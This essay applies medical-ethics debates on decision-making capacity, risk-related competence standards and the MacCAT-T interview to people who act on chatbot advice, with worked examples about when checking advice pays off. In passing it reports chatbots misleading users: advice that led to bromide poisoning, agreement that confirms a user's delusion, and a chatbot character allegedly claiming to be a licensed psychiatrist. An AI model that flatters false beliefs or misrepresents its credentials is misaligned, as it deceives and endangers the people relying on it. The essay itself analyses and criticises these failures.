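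The philosopher John Harris called the idea that a patient can be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it "palpable nonsense". Culver and Gert argue that a patient has to understand the same facts whether she accepts or refuses, so anyone who understands enough to accept also understands enough to refuse. They add that the point of finding a patient competent is to let her choose either way, which she can't do if the doctors would declare her incompetent as soon as she refused.

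They also describe a patient with puzzling symptoms who declines further tests because he is in no pain and would rather wait. One doctor thinks waiting is fairly safe, and another thinks it is dangerous. The doctors agree about everything the patient has said and understood, but because they disagree about the danger, under Drane's scale the first should find him competent and the second should not.

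Mark Wicclair, another early critic, thought that a promise to respect competent patients means little under a variable standard, since doctors can call a patient incompetent whenever they think the danger justifies overruling him. Wicclair also warned that the standard might drop so low for patients who agree with their doctors that these patients would pass "regardless of their mental status" (quoted in Berens and Kim, 2022, *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*).

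Brock replied that the promise would be empty only if the doctors' wish to overrule someone were the sole criterion for incompetence, but the patient's understanding and reasoning also count. He also argued that accepting and refusing are different decisions because people reach them by different reasoning. The first reply is fair, but the second doesn't help much, since a patient who is still undecided has to be able to follow the reasoning on both sides.

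*Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* offers a better solution. It argues that the patient's task is to choose between the options, so a serious danger in either option can raise the standard for the whole choice. Whether she is competent to decide then doesn't depend on which option she prefers. This removes the asymmetry and keeps the link to risk, but a confused patient who happily accepts a life-saving operation would also fail the standard, and somebody else would have to accept it for her.

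Culver and Gert would drop the risk-related standard and let doctors openly overrule a few competent patients. They would allow this only when a refusal would cause death or serious permanent injury and benefit nobody. Buchanan and Brock object that doctors would abuse this power against patients with unusual values. Culver and Gert answer that doctors can learn to apply a strict definition, and that doctors already overrule these patients while pretending the patients are incompetent.

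### Ability does not change with the stakes

The Stanford entry illustrates the critics' main point with a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. If she fails at breakfast, she eats scrambled eggs, but if she fails at an entrance exam, she might not get into chef school. Her chance of failing is one in ten in both cases, because her skill doesn't depend on the stakes.

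Raising the stakes does not change a person's ability, and few defenders of a risk-related standard would say it does. Lawlor (2016) points out in *Cake or Death?* that critics often confuse how competent someone is with how competent they need to be. He knows of nobody who thinks a patient's ability drops when she decides to refuse treatment. Similarly, a student who judges AI advice correctly nine times in ten has the same skill whatever the question, but that skill might be good enough for a question about breakfast and not for one about an exam.

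The philosopher Ian Wilks made the same argument using the example of an acrobat of middling skill, who he thinks is competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one. Lawlor's example comes from a routine by the comedian Eddie Izzard, in which the Church of England runs an inquisition and offers its victims "cake or death". Although the decision could hardly be easier, Lawlor thinks it makes sense to require more competence from somebody who answers "death".

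In *Risk-related standards of competence are a nonsense* (2022), Neil Pickering, Giles Newton-Howes and Simon Walker reject these examples. Douglas's *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements* (2022) reports that they suspect people who share Wilks's intuition of confusing competence with safety. The net makes the acrobat safer but doesn't affect whether he is competent. They may accept that harder decisions require more ability, but difficulty is different from danger. Choosing between two nearly identical mortgages is hard but not very dangerous, while deciding whether to drink bleach is dangerous but easy. They want an explanation of why danger as such should raise the ability required, and doubt that anyone can give one. They repeated their criticism later that year in *Risk-relativity is still a nonsense*.

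### Demanding more ability or better evidence

A partial answer is that assessors never observe competence directly. Douglas distinguishes the true standard, which is the level of ability that in fact makes a decision autonomous, from the test doctors use to guess whether a patient meets it. People choose the test but not the true standard, which may well be the same whatever the stakes. A harder test wrongly passes fewer patients but wrongly fails more. When wrongly passing someone would lead to a death, it is worth wrongly failing more patients to prevent it.

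Demanding more evidence of skill is different from demanding more skill. Suppose a restaurant wants the cooking student to succeed nine times in ten. For a quiet breakfast shift, the owner might watch her make two omelettes. This is weak evidence, because a cook who succeeds only half the time would get both right one time in four. For a wedding, the owner might ask for ten omelettes and require nine good ones. The mediocre cook would pass that test about once in a hundred attempts. The owner requires the same skill on both occasions but wants to be surer of it before the wedding.

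Wilks denied that checking more carefully is different from raising the standard. When Gita Cale proposed doing the first without the second, he replied that a teacher who sets an easier exam has lowered the standard for the grade, whatever the teacher calls it. He has a point about a single quick test with a movable pass mark, and Douglas's own proposal to vary the score a patient needs is close to that. But the two approaches lead to different results if the testing continues. A cook who succeeds nine times in ten can eventually prove it to an owner who wants better evidence, but she can never satisfy an owner who requires ninety-nine successes in a hundred.

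Lawlor adds the example of a man who is asked to choose between cake and death, and answers "cake" without knowing the English word "death". It is fine to give him cake, but absurd to say he was competent to choose, since he didn't understand the question. Nobody needs to check whether he was competent, because nothing bad will happen if he wasn't. If he had answered "death", someone should have checked that he understood.

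Berens and Kim reviewed 41 publications on the subject. Of these, 22 supported raising the required ability with risk, 12 supported raising only the required evidence, and 7 supported neither. None of the critics objected to requiring more evidence as risk rises. Much of the disagreement came from how the publications defined competence. All nine that defined it purely by the person's own abilities rejected a variable threshold, while 16 of the 17 that let outside circumstances count accepted one.

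*Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* (2021) also treats the matter as one of evidence. It starts from the presumption that patients have capacity and from the standard of a reasonable person. A refusal that few reasonable people would make is some reason to question that presumption. This explains why doctors examine refusals more closely than acceptances. It doesn't imply that a patient could be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, because a patient found unable to decide couldn't have competently accepted it either.

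The evidence version is better for judging reliance on AI. It explains why an assessor should look harder at a dangerous decision, without implying that the person became less able when the danger increased.

### When the advice comes from an AI

Doctors mostly question the capacity of patients who refuse treatment. Lawlor describes a 76-year-old in hospital who would receive treatment without any special check if he accepted it, but would undergo a careful assessment if he refused. Douglas justifies this difference on the grounds that health professionals are normally obliged to offer only treatments they believe are good for the patient, that they usually meet this obligation, and that their judgement is fairly reliable. Even if a patient who accepts turns out to lack capacity, she will probably get something that helps her.

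Douglas writes only about medicine, but his argument depends on facts about the adviser that may not hold for an AI. A consumer chatbot owes its users no professional duty of this kind, and its reliability varies a lot from one question to the next. A user who accepts its recommendation may be choosing something that no responsible person has looked at. The man with bromism could have gone on using table salt. A friend who followed the hospital habit, and questioned him only when he rejected ChatGPT's suggestions, would not have questioned him before he fell ill.

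Scrutiny should therefore depend on how dangerous the chosen option is, not on whether the person agrees with the adviser. Refusing AI advice can be the riskier choice. If a chatbot tells a man with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance and he goes to bed instead, his refusal deserves questioning.

Daniel's case falls in between, because his urologist had already screened the option the chatbot recommended. Only the choice between surveillance and surgery was left unchecked. If the chatbot had recommended a herbal cure instead, agreeing would have required much more scrutiny.

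An adviser's recommendation is itself evidence about how risky an option is. If a system has an excellent measured record of reading a certain type of scan, it may well be right when a doctor disagrees with it, and the disagreement might deserve a closer look than agreement would. An adviser, whether human or machine, earns the benefit of the doubt through a good record on the kind of question at hand or through supervision by someone responsible for its advice. A hospital's AI tool may have both, while a general-purpose chatbot answering an unusual medical question may have neither.

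Without expert help, people find it hard to judge how dangerous an option is, which is often why they asked the chatbot. But they can often see that a mistake would be serious without knowing whether the advice is mistaken. A layperson may not know whether it is safe to stop taking a heart drug, but still knows that being wrong about it could do serious harm.

### The freedom to take foolish advice

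Adults may take advice from horoscopes, uninformed acquaintances and their own bad instincts, so it would be strange to make them pass a special test before following a chatbot. Culver and Gert say that a competent patient may decide by flipping a coin, because people can have an ability without using it. The same reasoning should allow a competent person to follow a chatbot's advice.

The objection is decisive against raising the level of ability that people need before they may act on AI advice. Few laypeople can tell good oncology from bad, so a threshold that rose with the stakes could leave hardly anyone free to consult a chatbot about cancer. *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* is more favourable to risk-sensitive competence, which it defends as a way to protect people from paternalism, because those found competent gain a right against interference. But such a standard makes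 that right hardest to earn when a choice is dangerous, which is when others most want to interfere.

The objection is much weaker against asking for better evidence. A daughter who learns that her father plans to stop taking his heart drug on a chatbot's advice can ask what he typed, what the chatbot answered and whether he has called his doctor. Asking doesn't take the decision away from him. If he understands the danger and still wants to stop, he can, though she may still think he is relying on the chatbot foolishly. Constant questioning is tiresome and can turn into pressure, which is a good reason to save questions for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

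In some hard cases, a capable person is about to do himself grave and pointless harm, and Culver and Gert would sometimes allow force to stop him. With bad AI advice, it is usually possible to correct the person instead, because he wants what the advice promised and is wrong about whether it will work. The man with bromism would very likely have stopped if anyone had told him he was poisoning himself.

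### When a check is worth its cost

People who rely on an AI adviser have to decide how much checking a recommendation deserves. The simple calculation below helps with that decision. Its figures are invented, and the amounts could be in any currency.

Suppose that an adviser's recommendations are wrong 5% of the time, and that a check, such as a call to an expert, catches 60% of the errors in time to avoid the loss. Each check then has a 3% chance of preventing a mistake, because 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. Multiplying this by the cost of an error gives the value of the check:

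- If an error costs 10,000, the check is worth 0.03 × 10,000 = 300.
- If an error costs 100, the check is worth 0.03 × 100 = 3.

If the check costs 50, it is worth making when an error would cost 10,000 but not when it would cost 100. The break-even point is an error that costs about 1,667. The adviser and the check are equally reliable in both cases, so whether a person is sensible or careless to skip the check depends on what is at stake.

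The adviser's error rate matters as much as the stakes. If the advice were wrong only 0.5% of the time, the check on the 10,000 decision would be worth only 30, less than it costs. Most chatbot users don't know the error rate for their question, so they have to guess, and should guess high if the question is unusual.

The value of a check also depends on how many errors it catches. Suppose the user rereads the answer but knows little about the subject and catches only 5% of the errors. Rereading is then worth 25 when 10,000 is at stake. If the user's time would be worth more, say 50, rereading isn't worthwhile, but the decision is still dangerous. The user should find someone better at checking or choose an option that doesn't depend on the advice. Asking the same model again may be hardly better than rereading, because it can easily repeat the mistake.

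A check can also reject good advice. In this example, 95 recommendations in 100 are correct. If the check rejects 5% of those, it loses 4.75 good recommendations for every 3 bad ones it catches. If losing good advice is as harmful as following bad advice, the check does more harm than good, however high the stakes.

Small errors can add up. A check is worth a hundred times as much if its result holds for a hundred similar questions. Someone who plans to use a chatbot for all their bookkeeping might reasonably spend an afternoon testing it on accounts they already know to be right, though no single entry would justify that much time.

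The calculation also treats all losses of 10,000 alike, although losing that much could ruin one person and only annoy another. It should use the person's own view of how bad an error would be, for the same reason that a test of capacity should leave room for unusual values. Averages are a poor guide when an error can't be undone, because the person may never be able to make up the loss on later decisions. Removing Daniel's prostate can't be reversed, whereas surveillance usually leaves surgery available later, so a recommendation to operate would deserve more checking than a recommendation to wait. The difference is one of degree, since the cancer could spread during surveillance, and that can't be undone either.

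Finally, this calculation works only if the person who pays for the check is also the only one harmed by an error. A man who rewires his flat on a chatbot's instructions would pay for an electrician to check the work, but a fire could also harm his neighbours. If he counts only his own losses, he will check too little.

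## Testing a person's capacity to rely on an AI adviser

An assessor may need to ask whether a person was able to judge an AI's advice before asking whether they checked it enough. For example, a man who can't grasp that a chatbot's wiring instructions might be wrong won't think to pay an electrician to check them. Doctors assess whether patients are able to make treatment decisions by looking at four abilities. Most of this method can be applied to AI advice, once it is clear how much a layperson needs to know about the AI.

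### The four abilities and how clinicians measure them

In *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso took the four abilities from the legal standards for competence.

Understanding means grasping the relevant facts, such as what the illness is, what the treatment does and what could go wrong. Most writers want the standard to require more than this, but requiring much more would disqualify too many people.

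Appreciation means believing that the facts apply to oneself. The elderly woman with gangrenous feet understood what her surgeons told her but lacked appreciation. Buchanan and Brock also wanted patients to imagine what living with each outcome would be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most people are bad at predicting how they will feel, so an assessor who required this would have to judge much of the population incompetent.

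Reasoning means using the facts to compare the options. Expressing a choice means communicating the decision to someone else. This is worth testing because a stroke patient, for example, may understand everything but be unable to speak or gesture.

The MacCAT-T, the interview that Tan's group used with anorexia patients, measures all four abilities. It takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*. The clinician tells the patient about the condition, the recommended treatment and the alternatives, and asks the patient to explain this in their own words. The clinician then asks questions to find out whether the patient believes the information applies to them, how they compare the options, what they expect each one to do to their daily life, and whether their choice follows from what they have said. The clinician rates answers as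 adequate (2 points), partly adequate (1) or inadequate (0). The maximum scores are 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice.

Because the clinician explains first, the interview tests whether patients can understand the facts, not whether they already knew them. A test of someone's capacity to rely on AI should also start with an explanation. Many people have never heard that a chatbot can invent a reference, and a two-minute explanation may correct that ignorance.

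Clinicians who use the MacCAT-T score patients very consistently. In the original study, as summarised in the University of Western Ontario's *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly*, three raters scored 20 patients and 20 other people. Their agreement ranged from 0.87 for appreciation to 0.99 for understanding, where 1 is perfect. In *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, three consultant psychiatrists rated 39 inpatients and agreed even more closely. When two people interview the same patient on different days, their scores for the separate abilities differ more, but they usually still agree about whether the patient has capacity.

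The interview can't settle that question, however. *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* notes that researchers have proposed cut-offs, but that the manual gives no pass mark or total score. A total could mislead. For example, one patient might score 6, 0, 8 and 2 because she understands and reasons perfectly about an illness she is certain she doesn't have, while another scores 4, 3, 5 and 2. The first has 16 points and the second 14, but the second is much more likely to have capacity.

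Clinicians have to judge capacity without a gold standard, so nobody can show that a particular assessment is valid, as MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues (2023) stress in *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence*. They also cite evidence that doctors' own values influence their findings, and that poor communication is one of the most common reasons for finding that a patient lacks capacity. A patient may therefore do badly because the doctor didn't explain things well. The anorexia cases suggest that a patient may also do well in the interview yet lack something it doesn't measure.

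### The working rules

The test in England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 is whether a person can "use or weigh" information, where the MacCAT-T assesses appreciation and reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether these criteria are equivalent. Those who think they are argue that people don't "use" information they don't accept, and that weighing is a kind of reasoning.

Under the Act, a person is able to understand information if they can follow an explanation in simple language, pictures or any other form that suits them. They can pass the test even if they retain the information only briefly. But the relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice and of making no choice.

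The law presumes capacity, so a daughter who thinks her father can't decide about his heart drug has to give grounds for her view.

Since capacity is specific to a decision and a time, an assessor should try to see the person at their best. Doctors used to rely on the mini-mental state examination, in which patients say where they are and count down from 100 in sevens. It is now considered too general to show whether someone can make a particular treatment decision. A quiz on AI literacy would have the same fault. A man might explain correctly how engineers train a language model and still be unable to see that one is misleading him about his illness. Wrong answers would not prove incapacity either, since a woman who thinks the chatbot is inside her phone may still be a good judge of its recipes.

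A yes-or-no judgment of capacity can't rest on a diagnosis alone. *The MacCAT-T* (1997), the study that introduced the interview, compared 40 people recently hospitalised with schizophrenia or a related disorder with 40 people from the community. The patients did worse on average at understanding and reasoning, but many did just as well as the community group. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person's age, appearance or condition alone likewise can't establish incapacity. The Act's test also requires an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, so a healthy adult who believes everything a chatbot tells him may be foolish but doesn't lack capacity under English law.

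### What a person must understand about a chatbot

Any acceptable account of capacity has to find most ordinary adults capable most of the time. This rule, called inclusivity, does the most to settle how much a person must understand. Hardly anyone can explain how a language model gets from a question to an answer, so an assessor can't require that. Burton, Clayville and colleagues write in *The Heart of the Matter* that informed consent in medicine "presumes a user who never develops expertise of her own", and it is up to the expert to make things clear.

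Three facts seem both necessary and within almost everyone's reach:

- The adviser is a machine, and no person has checked its answer.
- It can be wrong and sound just as sure as when it is right.
- It has only the information about the user that somebody has given it.

The last of these needs care because many chatbots can search the web, remember earlier conversations or connect to other records. A person has to understand that a chatbot's advice on painkillers may ignore their kidney disease if nobody told it about the disease, but they don't have to know which of these features it has. Understanding the first fact doesn't require a view on whether machines could be conscious, since someone can think that a chatbot has feelings and still know that it isn't a doctor.

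Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, would add that patients need to know who remains responsible. A hospital that gives patients a chatbot should tell them. But it would be unfair to fail a consumer for not knowing who is responsible for a general-purpose chatbot when courts are still deciding that question.

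Appreciation, in this context, means believing that the advice the AI is giving you now could be wrong. Many people will say that chatbots make mistakes but that theirs has always been fine. This is ordinary optimism, which people also have about their driving, and treating it as incapacity would exclude too many people. The assessor should ask directly whether this answer could be wrong. Someone who says "I suppose so" has shown appreciation, but someone who can't entertain the possibility, whatever the evidence, may lack it.

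Reasoning is the ability to compare the recommendation with one's own aims, and it doesn't take medical knowledge. Daniel can tell whether "avoid surgery if possible" describes what he wants even though he can't recalculate his risk of metastasis.

The ability to express a choice changes the most. Anyone who can type to a chatbot can communicate, so the useful question is whether they could decline its advice, though this stretches the original concept. If a man's employer will sack him for departing from the AI's recommendation, he is able to refuse but is under pressure not to, which is a problem of voluntariness. It becomes a problem of capacity only if something in his own mind makes him unable to refuse, such as a belief that the chatbot will punish him.

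### Does opacity defeat informed consent?

Engineers call large AI models black boxes, and MacIntyre and colleagues say that even the people who operate one can't understand how it reaches its conclusions. One could therefore argue that nobody can give informed consent to act on such a model's advice, because consent requires understanding, and the most important thing to understand about a recommendation is surely why the adviser made it.

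If this argument were right, hardly any patient would ever have consented to treatment. Patients took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and few understand how experience leads a surgeon to say that a lump feels wrong. The argument also treats Daniel's two decisions as one. He has to consent to surveillance, and nothing about surveillance is opaque.

But a patient who hears a doctor's reasons can sometimes spot one that doesn't apply to him. An opaque system doesn't allow this check, so he needs a substitute, such as the system's good record on similar cases or an independent account of the options. A chatbot's own explanation is a poor substitute because, as Koliou and colleagues warn, a persuasive chain of reasoning is no evidence that the answer is correct.

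The difficult case is an AI that recommends an untried treatment for reasons nobody can explain, with no track record to go by. The patient can still understand that this is a gamble and accept it as one, much as people do when they join early drug trials. Koliou and colleagues report that, according to legal analyses from the US, Britain and Germany, existing consent law can handle AI with familiar concepts such as material risk and reasonable alternatives, though doctors may have to disclose more while the technology is experimental. Opacity is therefore a good reason to tell patients more about how well a system performs, but not to find that they lack capacity.

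### A model interview with Daniel

The interview below adapts the MacCAT-T to Daniel's case. It is an illustration and not a validated instrument, and it has no score. As in the original, the assessor, here his urologist, begins by explaining the facts. She tells Daniel that the chatbot is a computer program, that it can make confident mistakes, and that it had only the results he typed in. Then she asks:

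| Ability | Question | A passing answer | A failing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Who wrote the advice you got? | "A computer program. No doctor looked at it." | "The specialist who works there. She's seen my scans." |
| Understanding | If it were wrong, would it sound less sure? | "No, you said it can sound sure either way." | "It can't be wrong. It would have told me." |
| Understanding | What did it know about you? | "My PSA and the biopsy. I forgot to say that my brother had prostate cancer." | "Everything. It can see what's happening inside me." |
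| Appreciation | Could it have made a mistake in your case? | "I hope not, but it could have." | "It makes mistakes with other people. It was sent to look after me." |
| Reasoning | How does surveillance fit with what you want? | "I'd put up with a lot of tests to avoid being incontinent." | "I want the cancer out this month, whatever it costs me. So I'll have surveillance." |
| Choice | What would you do if you decided against its advice? | "Ring you and book the operation." | "I can't decide against it. It would know." |

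If Daniel's answer fails, the urologist should explain again and ask in different words, because he may have misheard or be joking. She can conclude little about his capacity unless he still fails after a decent explanation.

His admission about his brother is a pass, even though it reveals a serious omission, because it shows the ability being tested: he can see that the chatbot lacked the information. Whether he should have gone back and typed it in concerns how well he used that ability.

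"Because the chatbot said so" would be a weak answer to the question about reasoning, but Daniel wouldn't fail for giving it. He may have decided to let the chatbot weigh the medical considerations, or he may be lazy. The urologist could ask what he would do if surveillance turned out to involve something he hates. If he can answer, he is able to reason but hasn't bothered to.

It would also be wrong to take the cancer decision away from Daniel just because he failed the questions about the chatbot. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 defines capacity in relation to a "matter", and the matter here is his treatment. Even if he wrongly believes that a specialist wrote the chatbot's advice, he can choose surveillance as long as he has understood both options from his urologist and can weigh them. His mistake would matter much more if the chatbot were his only source of information about the disease.

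Most people who follow AI advice have no urologist to interview them, so one option is to have the chatbot ask the questions. MacIntyre and colleagues think AI might help doctors screen patients for capacity and notice their own biases. Koliou and colleagues oppose letting AI decide whether a patient has capacity. They say that completing a teach-back, in which patients explain the information in their own words, doesn't by itself establish capacity. A chatbot that reads only text can't detect that the user is drunk or in tears, and a user can paste in an answer from another chatbot. Its questions might still prompt a capable person to think.

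### Dementia and childhood

Burton and colleagues invented a patient, Joe, who has early dementia and an implanted defibrillator, a device that can restart his heart. His cardiologist tells him that the restarts would be very painful and that he would probably need them repeatedly. Joe asks to have the device turned off at his next visit, then changes his mind at home.

Changing his mind doesn't show that Joe lacks capacity, and patients may withdraw consent whenever they like. That would still be true if he had consulted a chatbot between the two decisions, though his family might blame it for the reversal. The cardiologist should talk to Joe when he is rested and somewhere familiar, and ask him what will happen if the device stays on and if it is turned off. He may have a steady reason, such as wanting to reach a grandchild's wedding. If he agrees with whoever spoke last, or his answer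 depends on how the chatbot phrased its advice, he probably isn't weighing the options.

Joe needs a specialist to turn off his defibrillator, who can notice if something is wrong. Burton and colleagues point out that technology users usually carry out their decisions themselves, and propose extending capacity to cover the ability to do so. A woman with dementia who adjusts her own insulin on a chatbot's advice has to be able to follow the instructions as well as judge them. She also makes the decision afresh every day, so understanding on Monday that the chatbot could be wrong isn't enough if by Thursday she thinks it is her nurse. Under English law, she can forget between decisions and still have capacity, as long as she can grasp the point each time, and a card beside the phone might be all the help she needs to do that.

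Children are not presumed to have capacity, so inclusivity doesn't protect them in the same way. In England and Wales, someone under 16 can consent to treatment if they have enough understanding and maturity, which lawyers call Gillick competence. Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025) explain in *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* that this is mainly a right to accept treatment. Parents or a court may still overrule a refusal in the child's best interests. Younger children can give assent, an uncoerced agreement to something an adult has authorised.

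A bright fourteen-year-old may understand chatbots better than her parents do, and would easily answer the questions about machines and mistakes. She would find it harder to weigh advice against her own aims, because these may not be settled yet. The same article gives the hypothetical case of Emily, an eleven-year-old gymnast with a curved spine, who has to weigh living with the curve for life against losing flexibility through surgery. A chatbot can explain the surgery in words that suit her age, but it can't predict how much she will care about gymnastics at thirty. An assessor should therefore accept a teenager's reliance on AI more readily when the consequences are near and reversible, as in treating a sprained ankle, than when they will shape her adult life.

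### When a chatbot confirms a delusion

A patient fails on appreciation if a delusion prevents him from believing what his doctors tell him about himself. Clinicians have to distinguish this from religious or cultural disagreement. A Christian Scientist who believes that only prayer can heal her rejects medical opinion as firmly as a deluded patient does, but she hasn't lost touch with reality.

Chatbots make the distinction harder. Before them, a man who believed his antipsychotic tablets were poison was more or less alone in believing it. Now, if he describes his evidence to a chatbot and it agrees, he can show his psychiatrist a well-written second opinion. Clinical research can address how often chatbots do this and whether they make anyone ill who would otherwise have stayed well, but the psychiatrist has to judge the man's capacity in any case.

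The chatbot agreed with the man in response to what he typed, so its agreement supports his account of the evidence but doesn't confirm the evidence itself. This makes it different from the Christian Scientist's church, which is a source of belief outside the patient. The church taught its doctrine before she came along and will go on teaching it if she leaves.

It is also possible that he isn't deluded. He may have asked an ordinary question about side effects, got an alarming and false answer, and believed it. Like the man who ate bromide, he would then have a mistaken belief but intact abilities. He would need accurate information rather than the treatment that a deluded patient may need.

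The best way to tell a misled man from a deluded one is to take away the support for his belief and see how he responds. The psychiatrist could show him the drug's safety record, or put the question neutrally to the same chatbot in a new conversation, since the answer may well change with the wording. A misled man will usually be puzzled and begin to doubt, while a deluded man is more likely to explain the new answer away, perhaps by saying that the hospital has tampered with the chatbot. The test is imperfect because sane people also cling to beliefs they have defended in public. A patient's insight may also come and go from one day to the next, so it would be rash to decide after a single conversation. Clinicians disagree about how much insight is enough.

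Sometimes a person's delusion is about the chatbot itself, for example that it has chosen him for a mission. He may still have capacity for most of the decisions he uses it for. If he asks how to fill in a tax return, the delusion doesn't affect whether he can judge the answer. But if the chatbot tells him to stop his tablets and he believes it can't be wrong about him, the delusion prevents him from weighing the advice, and he may well lack capacity for that decision. The psychiatrist should find out what he understands about the tablets apart from what the chatbot has told him. Often he won't believe he is ill, and would then lack capacity to refuse them even if he had never used the chatbot.

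### Whether understanding gained from an AI is one's own

Daniel may have learnt everything he knows about prostate cancer from the chatbot. One could object that his understanding is not his own, and that he passes the interview only because the chatbot coached him.

Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, think the objection misunderstands how people make decisions. People buying a house, for example, ask friends who have bought one, look at websites and hire a lawyer, rather than deciding after a single talk with the estate agent. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson call these supports scaffolding. They see them as part of deciding for oneself, and think a language model could be another. English law lends this view some support, since it accepts an explanation by "any other means" and doesn't exclude a computer.

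This seems right but incomplete. Knowledge from a book is the reader's own once she has learnt it, and the same should be true of knowledge from a chatbot. But Allen and colleagues also cite research in which people rated their own understanding more highly when they believed that experts understood the subject and that they could access the experts' knowledge. Someone with a chatbot open is in this position, so he may feel that he understands surveillance when he only knows where to ask about it.

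An assessor can test this capacity by asking the patient to close the chat, explain the choice in his own words, and say what he would do if a detail changed, such as the next biopsy showing a more aggressive tumour. Allen and colleagues suggest similar signs that a decision is authentic, including whether the patient remembers the key facts after a delay, can explain the choice in terms of his own values, and sticks to it on reflection. Forbidding all help would be too strict. If a patient needs the chatbot to translate medical English into Polish, taking it away would test her without help she will have at home.

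There is limited evidence that language models give patients this kind of understanding. Koliou and colleagues report that 11 of 13 conventional interactive tools improved comprehension, as did all three interventions in which staff talked to patients and had them explain the information back or answer questions. Research on language models has mostly examined documents. GPT-4 rewrote consent forms from 15 American medical centres, lowering their reading level from about 14 years of schooling to about 9. In a Korean study of liver surgery, the edited forms were easier to read, but reviewers thought they described the risks less well. None of the document studies showed that patients understood more.

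Allen and colleagues also worry about the chatbot's effect on patients' values. Many patients have never decided how much a longer life is worth to them compared with a more comfortable one, and they work it out while choosing. A chatbot that helps them may push them towards one answer through the order of its questions. Doctors do this too, and options have to be presented in some order, but the risk is still a good reason to ask Daniel whether he cared about avoiding incontinence before the chatbot brought it up. If he didn't, he may have discovered something true about himself, so his answer can't disqualify him, but the urologist will know what to go over with him again.

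A person shouldn't learn how far to trust a chatbot only from the chatbot itself. If Daniel learns something false about prostate cancer from it, he can still discover the mistake through his urologist, a leaflet or his next blood test. But if the chatbot also persuades him that it is reliable on the subject, he has no reason to consult any of them.

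## Judging how the person decided to defer

Someone who can judge an AI adviser may still rely on it badly. But an assessor can't demand that people work through the reasons for every piece of advice, because few could do that with a doctor's advice either. The assessor has to judge whether deferring to this adviser was a sensible way to settle this question. Doctors have some experience of this, since patients sometimes hand a decision back to them.

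### Telling the doctor "you decide"

*Practical approaches to the tasks of preserving autonomy and respecting vulnerability*, a 2025 review about critically ill adults, describes a competent waiver called "informed assent", in which an autonomous patient hears the relevant information and then, without expressly choosing, agrees to let the clinician decide. Some patients would rather not hear the information, and the law on this can be unclear. *Resolving the Uncertainty Following Harman v Director of Proceedings*, a University of Otago dissertation, examines whether New Zealand should let patients waive the right to be fully informed.

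Like valid consent, a waiver seems to need capacity, information and a voluntary choice. The patient has to know what kind of decision he is giving away, who will make it, and that he could make it himself. The doctor also has to agree to make the decision, and make it for the patient's benefit.

Someone who defers to a consumer chatbot can meet the first three conditions. Daniel, for example, can know that he is letting a machine choose between surveillance and surgery. But he can't meet the last condition, because nobody has taken on a duty to choose well for him. If he used a hospital's AI tool instead, his doctor would still owe him care.

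People can sometimes give up this kind of protection knowingly. *The fiduciary obligation of the physician-researcher in phase IV trials* quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel on fiduciaries, such as trustees and doctors, whom the law obliges to act in someone else's interest. Frankel thinks people can release a fiduciary from most duties if the fiduciary warns them that they are on their own in this transaction and gives them the information they need, and if they have the legal capacity to bargain independently. Most chatbot users have no fiduciary to release, but these conditions fairly describe someone who goes without one on purpose.

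Chatbot disclaimers are a sort of warning, but a poor one if the character claims to be a licensed psychiatrist, as the Emilie character allegedly did. The information condition is harder to meet, because users learn from a disclaimer that answers may be wrong but not how often answers to their kind of question are wrong. Someone who types "you decide" therefore needs some other reason to expect a good decision.

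### Letting a verdict replace one's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority's directive replaces the reasons people would otherwise act on. According to *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025), this idea inspired Linda Zagzebski's theory of belief, known as pre-emption. In this theory, a person replaces their existing evidence with the testimony of an epistemic authority, meaning someone much better placed to know. A pre-emptionist who learns that a reliable radiologist has found a fracture accepts that finding instead of averaging it with their own impression that the arm looks fine.

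The main argument for pre-emption is that if an adviser is right more often than you are, mixing your own opinions with its verdicts may make you right less often than following the verdicts alone.

In an invented example, an adviser answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, a user answers correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 100 questions, they will agree on about 66 and disagree on 34. When they disagree, the adviser is right 27 times and the user 7 times. If the user always follows the adviser, he gets 90 right. If he keeps his own answer in half of the disagreements, and chooses them no better than chance, he gains 3.5 correct answers and loses 13.5, which leaves him with 80.

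So weighing one's own reasons does lower accuracy if it means overruling a better adviser whenever one feels strongly. But the user's opinion still contains information. The answer is right about 95% of the time when the two agree (63 out of 66), but the adviser is right only 79% of the time when they disagree (27 out of 34). The user should still follow the adviser in those cases, but a one-in-five chance of a mistake may justify calling an expert, and a user who had put his own opinion aside completely would not know when to call.

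The user can even do better than the adviser if he can tell in which disagreements he is likely to be right. Suppose that in 8 of the 34 he knows a relevant fact that the adviser lacked, and that he is right in 6 of those 8. If he overrules the adviser only in those 8, he gets 90 + 6 − 2 = 94 right.

This becomes much harder as the adviser improves. If the adviser were right 99% of the time, the same user would still disagree with it about 30 times in 100, but on average he would be right in fewer than one of those disagreements. He would need a very good reason to overrule it.

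### Lange's objections

Lange takes three standard objections to pre-emption and argues that they are worse for AI.

- An authority can miss something that the layperson knows. People may notice this with a human expert, but a system with excellent statistics seems to have taken everything into account, so users assume that it has already considered their reasons.
- Pre-emption can trap people in a corrupt community, because someone who has learnt to trust a bad authority will set aside the evidence against it. AI systems can also shape what people see, often invisibly, and so hide the evidence that would have warned them.
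- Pre-emption asks people to let go of their own grounds for a belief. A human expert can usually offer other grounds. A doctor who adopts the output of an opaque diagnostic system may be left with a conclusion and no grounds at all.

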